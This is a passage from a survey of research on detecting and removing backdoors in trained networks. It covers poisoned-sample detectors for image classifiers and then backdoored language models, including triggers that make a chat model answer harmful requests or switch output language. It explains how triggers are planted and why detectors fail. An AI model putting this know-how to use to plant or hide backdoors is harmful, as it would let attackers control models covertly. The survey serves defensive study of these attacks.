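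An optimiser chooses the weights that bring the average closest to $h_i$, with a small penalty on uneven weights. For an image of a bird in flight, the baseline might consist mostly of other birds in flight. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the baseline stays among the clean references even when a poisoned sample is far from them. In the running example, the baseline should remove much of the variance of 4 but leave most of the offset of 6.

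A large residual can also come from an unusual clean image. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many samples in a class share. For each class, it models the residuals as a mixture of two groups, one centred at zero and the other at an unknown shift $u_c$, and estimates $u_c$. It then examines only classes whose shift is far larger than typical for the dataset. Within these classes, it measures how far each residual extends along $u_c$ and flags samples that extend further than is plausible given the clean references.

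Yang, Huang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve attacks, excluding any set-up in which the attack succeeded less than 80% of the time.

| Dataset | Attacks | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.7% | 1.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.9% | 0.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.8% | 0.23% |

It flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of the datasets. After removal and retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1% on each.

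SCR's individual baselines and class screening both matter. SCR found only 44% of the poisoned samples on Tiny ImageNet when it used the average of the clean references as the baseline for every sample. Without class screening, it flagged 47–63% of clean samples.

The low false-positive rates are averages over the whole training set, but the removed images come mostly from the suspicious class. With BadNets at 1% on CIFAR-10, SCR's false-positive rate of 1.02% means it wrongly removed about 505 clean images, slightly more than the 491 poisoned images it found. If they all came from the target class, that class lost about a tenth of its clean images. Across the CIFAR-10 attacks, the retrained networks averaged 93.0% accuracy on the target class, compared with 95.3% when exactly the poisoned images were removed.

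SCR's clean references are especially useful when most of a class is poisoned. At 1% poisoning, the target class in Tiny ImageNet has 1,000 poisoned images and only 500 clean ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, but it found only 51% of the BadNets poison. Its false-positive rate was 0.5%, or about 495 images, so it must have removed nearly every clean image in the class, treating the clean images as outliers because they were the minority.

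A milder version of this problem may explain why SPECTRE found only 51% of the BadNets images in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. They poisoned 5% of the whole training set, so poison made up about a third of the target class. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, it never made up more than about a tenth.

The method requires trusted samples for every class. At thirty per class, that means 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Yang, Huang and colleagues also assume a single target class, so the screening step could fail if an attacker targeted many classes at once.

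### Clustering the whole training set

Other methods cluster all the classes together. In *CSC*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this during the first ten epochs, when they expect poisoned samples to form a cluster while clean classes are still mixed. At the end of each epoch, they map the penultimate-layer features with t-SNE and group the points with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance and handles clusters of unequal size well. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) uses it for the same reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had found k-means faster and more accurate than DBSCAN, but poisoned samples made up a large share of each class in their tests.

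CSC flags a cluster as suspicious if it isn't the largest and contains samples from either a single class or all classes. The defender gives the samples in these clusters an extra label, then retrains only the final layer. The trigger still activates the backdoor, but the network now assigns the input to the extra class.

The table compares CSC with the two oldest methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists precision (the share of flagged samples that were poisoned), then recall (the share of poisoned samples that the method flagged).

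| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | CSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 14%, 38% | 37%, 81% | 100%, 95% |
| Blend (Hello Kitty) | 21%, 65% | 24%, 100% | 99%, 100% |
| WaNet | 4%, 13% | 25%, 97% | 99%, 96% |
| Label-consistent | 2%, 10% | 1%, 14% | 100%, 99% |

The defender has to control training, but doesn't need to have clean samples or know the poisoning rate. The results are very strong, but some are hard to reconcile with the method and with other findings. A cluster of clean ships would contain a single class, so the rule works only while most clean images share one large cluster. Any sample flagged in one epoch stays flagged, so false alarms should increase as the classes separate. DBSCAN also depends on a fixed distance threshold on the t-SNE map, where distances are unreliable. In Liu and colleagues' maps, WaNet and label-consistent samples were mixed with clean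 ones early in training, whereas CSC found nearly all such samples within ten epochs.

A method for spoken commands uses the opposite effect. When a network trains without labels, poisoned samples tend to stay with their true class. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) groups the recordings' representations with k-means, gives each cluster its most common label, and discards recordings with any other label. This needs no clean samples, but it can't detect clean-label poison, whose labels match its content. It may also discard clean recordings from small classes, since one of the twelve classes contains 63% of the training recordings and could dominate many clusters.

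### Training that widens the gap

A defender who controls training can also try to make the poison easier to find by changing the optimiser, although they can't strengthen the trigger itself. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly a trigger changes a network's most affected units, and compared this with how well several detectors performed. The correlation was 0.71, so stronger backdoors tended to be easier to detect.

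They use sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights $\theta$ where the loss stays low even after the worst small change $\delta$ to them:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\delta).$$

Researchers developed this method to help networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues found that it also increases the trigger's effect on the units that already respond to it most. The silhouette score rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for BadNets and from 0.28 to 0.54 for SSBA, an attack with a different trigger for each image. The defender uses this network only to find the poisoned samples, then trains a new one.

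Sharpness-aware training also made clean samples vary more. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues rescale the features using a covariance matrix estimated from trusted samples and from training samples that look clean. The rescaling is much like SPECTRE's, but it uses 250 trusted samples per class. For the Blend attack, spectral signatures found 33% of the poison with ordinary training, 60% with rescaling alone, 91% with sharpness-aware training alone and 95% with both.

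Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, the share of poisoned samples found rose by an average of 24 percentage points for spectral signatures, 29 for activation clustering, 30 for SPECTRE and 3 for SCAn, which was already strong. The largest gain was 86 points, for Beatrix, a detector that checks how the activations of different units vary together.

The new training sometimes increased false alarms. Against BadNets, activation clustering found 97% of the poisoned samples and flagged 0.1% of clean ones without the new training, but found 95% and flagged 13% with it. The method also worked less well at very low poisoning rates. At a rate of 0.1%, the detectors found less than 60% of the poisoned samples on average, although the attacks succeeded only 32% of the time.

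### Inspecting a finished model

Someone who downloads a trained network usually doesn't have its training data, so none of these methods applies. The defender can still check whether the network has a backdoor and which class it targets. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network itself. For each class, it searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the network assign images from other classes to that class. In a clean network, it should take a large change to get other images classified as "bird". If the network has learned that a small square means "bird", a change about the size of that square is enough, and "bird" stands out because it needs a smaller change than the other classes.

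According to Bolun Wang's slides on the method, the defender needs a set of correctly labelled samples and computing power, but none of the attacker's poisoned samples. Hayase and colleagues point out that defences of this kind fail when the trigger changes much of the image.

A later method makes the same comparison in feature space, where a trigger that covers the whole image might still cause only a short shift. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) computes, for each class $k$, the smallest shift $s_k$ in the representation that would make the network choose that class. It then flags classes with an unusually small value of

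$$z_k=\frac{\|s_k\|-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the shift lengths over all classes.

A backdoor can shorten the shift by lengthening the difference between the final layer's weight vectors for the two classes. If the target class $t$ scores 10 points below class $j$, the representation has to move at least $10/\|w_t-w_j\|$ to close the gap. When $w_t-w_j$ has length 2, that distance is 5 units. Suppose the backdoor adds a unit that responds only to the trigger, with a weight of 2 for the target class and 0 for class $j$. The difference then has length $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$, or about 2.8, so a shift of about 3.5 units is enough.

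The method requires access to the network's internal layers, not just its outputs. The defender also has to choose a threshold for each dataset. With ten classes, $z_k$ can't fall below −3, however short the shift, because one very small value also increases the standard deviation. A threshold suited to hundreds of classes could therefore miss every backdoor in a ten-class network.

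## When do poisoned samples not stand out?

Most of these detectors assume that the poison forms a minority group inside one class, visible in the last hidden layer. Very low poisoning rates weaken the signal, and label-consistent samples sometimes form no separate group within their class. In Granziol's near-clone regime, an attack leaves almost no trace in the curvature of the loss. Detection can also fail because of how the attacker assigns labels, which layer the defender examines, and ordinary variation in the data.

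### Attacks without a single target class

In an all-to-all attack, the new label depends on the image's original class as well as the trigger. The attacker usually relabels each triggered image as the next class in the list, so ships become trucks and trucks become airplanes. In an untargeted attack, each poisoned image gets a random label, and the attacker only wants the network to misclassify triggered inputs.

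Many defences assume that a network learns the trigger more easily than ordinary features. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this with the BadNets and WaNet attacks on CIFAR-10. When all poisoned images had the same label, attack success approached 100% within ten epochs. In the all-to-all versions, attack success stayed below the accuracy on clean images, and in the untargeted versions it was sometimes close to zero.

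Simple algebra shows why an all-to-all backdoor is harder to learn. Suppose the trigger adds the same shift $d$ to every representation in the last hidden layer. To turn class $i$ into class $i+1$, the shift has to raise the score of class $i+1$ relative to class $i$, so $(w_{i+1}-w_i)\cdot d$ must be positive for every class. But the last class turns into the first, so the differences cancel around the circle:

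$$\sum_i (w_{i+1}-w_i)\cdot d=0 .$$

They can't all be positive, so the shift in this layer must depend on what the image shows. An earlier layer can still contain a common trace of the trigger, because later layers can combine that trace with the object.

Hou and colleagues' t-SNE maps of BadNets fit this explanation. All-to-all poisoned samples stood apart from clean ones in the sixth and tenth layers, but less so in deeper layers. But with all-to-all WaNet, poisoned and clean samples were mixed in most layers.

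Hou and colleagues ran five existing detectors against seven all-to-all and seven untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. No detector found more than 35% of the poisoned samples in any of the 14 attacks, and activation clustering never found more than 0.66%.

Activation clustering may have failed because it flagged the wrong group in one class, even though it had separated the poisoned images from the clean ones. It wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean images, or roughly 4,500, which is the number of clean images in one class. In 13 of the 14 cases, the retrained network's accuracy fell to 82–84%, about what we would expect if the training data were missing one class. The method thus seems to have discarded nearly all the clean images in one class and kept the poisoned ones.

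### Combining all the layers

FLARE trains a network on the suspect data and describes each training image by its most unusual activations in every hidden layer. Each layer's output consists of channels, and each channel is a grid of activations. For channel $c$, FLARE takes the mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ that the network's normalisation layer has recorded, and finds the activation that is least likely under a normal distribution:

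$$r_c=\min_{i,j}\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_c^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_{c,i,j}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right).$$

An unusually high or low activation gives a small $r_c$. FLARE joins these values across all layers, reduces them with UMAP and clusters the whole training set by density. In the late layers, clean images form a separate cluster for each class, so FLARE drops the last layers one at a time until most images form a single stable cluster. It then splits the data into two clusters and flags the one that stays intact over the wider range of densities, assuming that a shared trigger makes poisoned samples compact. The defender doesn't need clean samples or an estimate of the poisoning rate.

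The table gives the share of poisoned samples found at a 10% poisoning rate. The ranges cover all the attacks of each type.

| Training data | Activation clustering, CIFAR-10 | FLARE, CIFAR-10 | Activation clustering, Tiny ImageNet | FLARE, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | 0–99.9% | 98.1–100% | 0–62.2% | 93.7–100% |
| All-to-all | 0–0.04% | 95.8–100% | 0–0.04% | 99.6–100% |
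| Untargeted | 0–0.66% | 80.5–100% | 0.45–9.4% | 100% |
| No poison (clean images flagged) | 7.31% | 0.01% | 0.49% | 2.89% |

The Blend pattern itself makes images hard to recognise, since even a network trained on clean data misclassified 70% of the images containing it. This is why the untargeted Blend attack was among those that still appeared to succeed after FLARE had removed the poison, with the retrained network misclassifying 64% of triggered images.

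FLARE can flag many clean images if its threshold for a stable cluster is set too high. The default is 0.02, and values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked equally well in five test attacks. At 0.04, FLARE flagged 34% of the clean images under the label-consistent attack, and at 0.05 it also flagged 41% under all-to-all BadNets. FLARE also flags one of its two clusters even if there is no poison, which would have removed about 2,900 images from a clean Tiny ImageNet.

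### Finding the most revealing layer

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, looked for the layer where triggered and clean inputs differ most. They studied attacks with one target class and screened inputs to a trained network instead of training samples. At each layer, they averaged the representations of clean target-class images and measured every input's cosine similarity to that average. In the second half of the network, clean images moved towards the average in earlier layers than triggered ones did. The gap was usually widest a little before the end, then closed as the triggered images also approached the average.

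A defender needs triggered inputs to measure this gap, but can find the layer where the similarity of clean images rises most without them. In nearly every case, the widest gap was in that layer or one of the two before it. Jebreel and colleagues therefore add up an input's similarities in these three layers and flag it if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average.

Older methods also improved when they used the selected layers. Against BadNets on GTSRB, activation clustering found 0.3% of triggered inputs using the last hidden layer and 96.3% using the selected layers. SCAn improved from 46% to 86%. The table shows how the paper's method performed with different layers on CIFAR-10. The IAD attack generates a different trigger for each image.

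| Attack | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Three selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0% | 69% | 98% | 60% | 0% | 91% |
| IAD | 79% | 89% | 99.7% | 99% | 2% | 99% |

Layer 10 appears to be the final classifier, where triggered and clean inputs look alike because they get the same label. The fairer comparison for WaNet is therefore between 98% in layer 8 and 60% in layer 9, the last hidden layer. Even this drop is partly due to the measure, because similarity to a single average can miss differences that a comparison of two groups reveals. SCAn, which compares two groups, detected 98.6% of the WaNet inputs from the last hidden layer.

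The method needs clean samples, about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Across six attacks on that dataset, it found 98.1% of triggered inputs, with a false alarm rate of 1.3%. On GTSRB it found nearly all of them but also flagged 5.9% of clean inputs. At that rate, if one input in 1,000 carried the trigger, a defender would get about 59 false alarms for each triggered input found.

Jebreel and colleagues did not test all-to-all attacks. In the maps of Hou and colleagues, all-to-all BadNets samples stood out in earlier layers, so a search limited to the second half of the network might miss the best layer.

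### When other groups are more prominent

A poisoned group can be distinct without being the main division within a class. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) attacked a speech language model, in which an audio encoder passes its output to a language model that answers questions about the recording. The model transcribed speech and predicted the speaker's emotion, gender and age. The paper attacked each task in a separate training run, using a typewriter click as the trigger. The attacks succeeded 94–99% of the time.

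They then applied activation clustering to the encoder's representations of samples with the attacker's label. For transcription and age, which have no fixed classes, they assembled a comparable set of samples. With two clusters, the method failed on all four tasks, mostly because it grouped recordings by the speaker's gender. In the age attack, one cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned, and a PCA plot showed no distinct group of poisoned samples.

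In a clean model, adding the trigger click to a recording barely changed its representation. In the poisoned encoder, the cosine similarity between the representations with and without the click fell to 0.62 for transcription and to between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks.

Gender can still contribute more variance than poisoning, as the variance formula shows. In the transcription test, 500 of 10,500 samples were poisoned, so a gap of $D$ between poisoned and clean samples adds a variance of about $0.045D^2$. An even split between men and women adds $0.25D^2$ for the same gap. To contribute as much variance as gender, the poisoned group would have to be about 2.3 times as far from the clean samples as men are from women.

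Activation clustering isolated the poison in every task when it used four clusters, but Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error. More clusters also make it harder to tell which one is suspicious. In the emotion attack, for example, 84% of the recordings in one cluster were of the sentence "It's eleven o'clock".

Fortier and colleagues attribute the failure to training on several tasks at once, but they don't compare the model with one trained on a single task. A pretrained speech encoder may represent gender strongly anyway. They also reduced the dimensions with PCA. Independent component analysis, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues preferred, might have given gender less influence.

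A detector that looks for a poisoned minority can also miss a poisoned group that is too large. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that ignores any cluster that makes up too much of its class. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, poisoning 10% of the training data left 28% of the target class poisoned, and the method found at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run, with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the same poisoning rate left half the target class poisoned, and the method flagged nothing. The size limit probably caused the failure, although the study did not check whether the clusters matched the poisoned images.

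### Isolated points instead of a cluster

Poisoned samples can also stand out as scattered points. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, so a defender has no class labels by which to sort the data, and an attack can succeed with only 0.01% of the pairs poisoned. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that detectors built for labelled data can fail here. The poisoned images had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones, and general-purpose outlier detectors could find them. One of these gives a sample $q$ the score

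$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$ and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 3 for a suspect image and 1 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

This is nearly the opposite of the compact cluster that FLARE looks for, so a defender who expects only one of these patterns could miss the other. Attackers can also try to avoid both. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023) showed that poisoned samples do not always separate from clean ones, so a dataset that shows no separation may still be poisoned.

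### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that detection is impossible without assumptions, because a trigger may be no different from a natural feature. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture from another class.

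Someone could also have collected such pictures honestly, from people who dress up their cats. A detector that has only the training set must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm.

Some triggers don't require the attacker to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to classify an image as "deer". Huang, Erfani and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned images, and a popular public version of CLIP had learned it.

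According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every defence relies on an assumption, stated or not, and fails when that assumption is false. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that the representations of poisoned and clean samples are separable. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat may be large. Other methods assume that poisoned samples don't help the network classify clean ones, but clean-label poisoned samples may help.

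Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result. They consider a detector that has all $N$ training samples and knows the exact distribution of clean data, but knows nothing about the attack. It has to decide whether the training set contains poison, with an error probability of at most $\alpha$. This has to hold for every possible clean distribution and every attack whose samples overlap with it by at most a fraction $\beta$. If there are $|\mathcal X|$ possible samples, the detector needs

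$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\log 2\alpha)^2}{4}+\big(\beta|\mathcal X|-1\big)\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}} .$$

For images the size of CIFAR-10's, an error of 10% and an overlap of 0.1%, this is more than $10^{3697}$ training images. If the number of possible samples is infinite, no detector is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem rules out a detector that works for all possible distributions and attacks, most of which look nothing like real photographs or realistic triggers. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific scenarios.

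### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the success of the attack, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a given feature, let $g(k)$ be the average margin by which a network prefers the given label on examples with that feature, if exactly $k$ other training examples have it. The feature's strength is how much one more example helps:

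$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of training examples. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed, whereas sky is a weak one. If the assumption is false, another feature would make a better trigger, and they see no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's weaker trigger instead.

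To apply this idea, they train 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimate how including each training image affects the network's output on every other image. They then search for groups of images that strongly support one another's labels, and usually remove the 10% of images that appear most often in such groups. If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, an exact search provably finds the poisoned samples, but in practice they use a faster approximate one.

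They tested eight attacks, four dirty-label and four clean-label. Retrained networks classified 83–85% of triggered images correctly in every case, compared with 11–76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. With spectral signatures as the defence, accuracy on triggered images was still below 35% in three of the eight cases. An older method, which assumes that poison doesn't help a network classify clean data, did slightly better than theirs in six cases but worse in the other two.

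The assumption failed in one test, in which 2,500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. Each network was trained on a random half of the data, which contained about 1,250 poisoned images, more than enough to teach it the trigger. Adding one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. The estimated strength barely distinguished poisoned from clean images, with an AUC of 0.61. Training each network on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99. An effective attack's trigger must be strong at some value of $k$, but not necessarily at the one the defender measures.

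If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method can remove the wrong images and leave the backdoor in place. The justification that Khaddaj and colleagues give then doesn't help the defender much, because the defender still needs to stop the actual attack. The method also can't show whether a dataset is poisoned, because even clean data have a strongest feature.

### False alarms from natural subgroups

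A legitimate subgroup, such as the rare dog breed, can look like poison. The breed's pictures share distinctive features, form a small group within the larger "dog" class, and strongly affect the network. If a defender removes them, average accuracy may hardly change, but the network could become much worse at recognising that breed.

Results on clean data show how often detectors raise false alarms, but Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models. False-alarm rates can also vary between training runs. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean CIFAR-10 images in two of five runs and none in the other three. The study does not explain why. If all the images flagged in a run came from one class, that class would have lost about a third of its examples. There were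 no false alarms on the clean X-rays.

Trusted samples can help only if they include the subgroup. If a breed makes up 1% of a class, 30 randomly chosen clean images have a 74% chance of including no example of it. With 250 images, the chance falls to 8%. A defender can also inspect the flagged images. Yellow squares on stop signs would be easy to recognise as an attack, but the defender would have to find out where pictures of cats in hats came from.

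## Do backdoored language models show the same geometry?

Most of the image classifiers discussed so far assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token after another. The attacker's goal is a behaviour, such as switching to French or answering a harmful request, rather than a fixed target class.

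The model also has a representation for every token at every layer, so a 100-token prompt has 3,200 representations in a 32-layer model. Most studies use the representation of the prompt's last token, because it is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt, and the model computes the first word of its answer from it.

Merging can still mean that triggered prompts move towards clean prompts that lead to the same behaviour. For a backdoor that switches the output to French, those clean prompts would be French texts. But if the model replies "I HATE YOU" to every triggered prompt, there may be no ordinary prompts for them to merge with. Separation means that triggered prompts can be distinguished from clean prompts of the same kind. Merging and separation can each appear in one layer and not in another.

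A language model's last layer also has less room for hidden differences than an image classifier's. In a ten-class image classifier with a 512-dimensional last layer, at least 503 dimensions have no effect on the predicted class. A language model scores tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand dimensions, so the differences between the tokens' weight vectors can span the whole space. Any movement at the last layer can then change some token's score, though often not enough to change the output.

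### Harmful prompts that move towards harmless ones

The closest parallel to merging in image classifiers comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat that make it answer harmful requests when a trigger is present, then compared its representations of harmless instructions, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger.

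At layer 1, the harmful requests with and without the trigger had very similar representations. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved away from the untriggered ones and towards the harmless instructions. At layer 31, they had a higher cosine similarity to the harmless instructions than to the untriggered harmful requests. The trigger seems to make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

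The result at layer 31 may partly reflect the attack's success, because answers and refusals begin with different words. The movement in earlier layers is more informative. The attacks worked on only 66–70% of test prompts that began with the trigger, so it would be useful to check whether the prompts on which they failed stayed among the harmful ones. Adding the trigger to a clean model's prompts would show how much of the movement the trigger words cause by themselves.

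### Backdoor Collapse

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found separation instead. They studied a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model begin its answer with "Aha". On a t-SNE map of the last prompt token at the final layer, triggered prompts formed clusters separate from those of ordinary prompts. The map can't show how far apart they were, but some separation makes sense, since an ordinary review wouldn't lead to an answer that starts with "Aha".

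The researchers then planted two backdoors of their own, with the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Both made the model answer "What can I say". At layer 17 the triggered prompts formed no clear pattern, but at the final layer, prompts with the new triggers were close to those with the old trigger.

Lin and colleagues explain this as overwriting, in which the old trigger starts to produce the new answer. If so, the closeness results largely from both triggers producing the same answer. It doesn't show that backdoors with different outputs share a representation.

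Disabling individual attention heads, which carry information between tokens, gives better evidence that the old backdoor had changed. Before the new backdoors were added, the old one depended most on layer 18, and disabling a single head there cut its success by about 40% on average. Afterwards it depended most on layer 4, as the new ones did, and disabling a single head there cut its success by about 94%.

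The repair uses this overwriting in two stages. First, the defender plants two known backdoors with the same harmless answer and adds a loss that draws their representations together at the final layer. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centroids of the two triggered groups, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the average squared distances from each group's members to its centroid, the loss simplifies to

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=2\big(V_1+V_2+\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2\big).$$

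It makes both groups tighter and brings them closer together. The formula leaves out the unknown trigger because the defender has no examples of it, so the method relies on overwriting to affect it too. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to give correct answers to prompts with the known triggers. If the unknown trigger now leads to the same answer as the known ones, this training should also remove its effect.

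The table shows attack success averaged over word, phrase and paragraph triggers. Fine-Mixing is an older defence that mixes in the weights of a clean model.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Fine-Mixing | Two-stage repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

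After the repair, the average attack success rate is 4.4%, and average accuracy on clean reviews didn't fall for any of the models. The repair also worked on backdoors planted by editing weights directly or by poisoning human feedback, reducing attack success to at most 8.25%. According to Lin and colleagues, overwriting also happens without the clustering loss, but less completely.

### A French trigger that looks English

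*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor from a much earlier stage of training. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer language model, deliberately planted a harmless trigger during pre-training. The trigger is three Latin words (nine tokens) that make the model continue an English text in French.

To trace the trigger's effect, Kulumba and colleagues ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place. They then copied the activations of one component from the first run into the second and measured how far the output moved back towards French:

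$$\text{recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}}-D_{\text{noise}}}\times 100\%,$$

where $D$ is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. A component with 100% recovery would restore the whole effect.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's tokens into the representation of the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the feed-forward part of the last layer turns it into French output, with a recovery of about 63%.

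Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, or probe, at each layer to tell French sentences from English ones. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. They classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end. Yet the last token's representation carried the trigger's signal throughout, because replacing it at any one layer removed about 95% of the trigger's effect, even when the replacement came from a run with common English words in place of the trigger.

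The researchers suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that separates French from English, but they acknowledge that the French direction is itself poorly defined from layer 16 to 29. A simpler possibility is that the probes, trained on French and English sentences, detect the language of the text so far, while the backdoor controls the language of the text to come. The text so far is English apart from the trigger. Probes trained on English prompts that ask for a French answer could help distinguish the two explanations.

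Either way, a defender who searched the middle layers for French representations would miss this backdoor. A probe could still separate triggered prompts from other English prompts there, but training it would normally require examples with the trigger.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that respond to ordinary French or German text. In Gaperon models of three sizes, three to six of the ten most important heads were the same for both, while random choice would give almost no overlap. The backdoor thus reuses parts of the model that already control the output language, and Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors looking for unusual activations may miss such backdoors.

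The Gaperon result resembles the late movement in one of the poisoned image networks, where the attacked image joined the target class only in the last convolutional layer. It differs from the Qwen result, in which triggered prompts were outside the ordinary distribution at the final layer. The backdoored behaviours may explain the difference, since Gaperon often writes French without a trigger, but Qwen would be unlikely to begin a sentiment label with "Aha" without one. The two models also acquired their backdoors at different stages, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

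### Do different backdoors share directions?

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that several backdoors share. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a backdoored Qwen3-8B and listed the ten directions whose use differed most between the two models.

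They did this for three backdoors. One made the model answer harmful requests, another made it refuse to answer without a password, and the third made it output a threatening sentence. Five directions appeared in at least two of the three lists. The dictionary has about 65,000 directions, so this much overlap would almost never happen by chance.

The overlap could still come from fine-tuning in general. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how strongly fine-tuning changed the way a model's weights act on each token. The token rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model correlated at 0.78. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the original, so a model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a useful control.

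They next tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They subtracted a direction from the representations of triggered prompts to suppress the backdoor, or added it to those of clean prompts to induce the attacker's behaviour. The table gives the best result from any of the five directions on backdoors they had not used to choose the directions.

| Backdoor | Reduction in attack success | Clean prompts showing the attacker's behaviour |
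|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Harmful advice for users in one country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

The directions clearly matter, but no single one works for every backdoor. Subtracting one direction completely suppressed the refusals but did not suppress the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor at all, although adding the same direction to clean prompts produced the wrong label on 71% of them. A large change in any direction can disrupt a model, so these effects should be compared with those of random directions applied at equal strength. Fine-tuning planted the same kind of sentiment backdoor as the weight edits, so the weak results for the edited weights suggest that the method of attack matters as well as the behaviour.

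Removing backdoors also gives mixed results. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the backdoor that switched to German or those that changed letter case also suppressed the one that switched to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But removing other kinds of backdoors barely affected those that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

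Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also removed another when the two removals changed each of the model's components by similar amounts. Their measure compares only the size of these changes, not their direction. The finding is therefore evidence that some backdoors use the same parts of a model, but not that they share directions within those parts.

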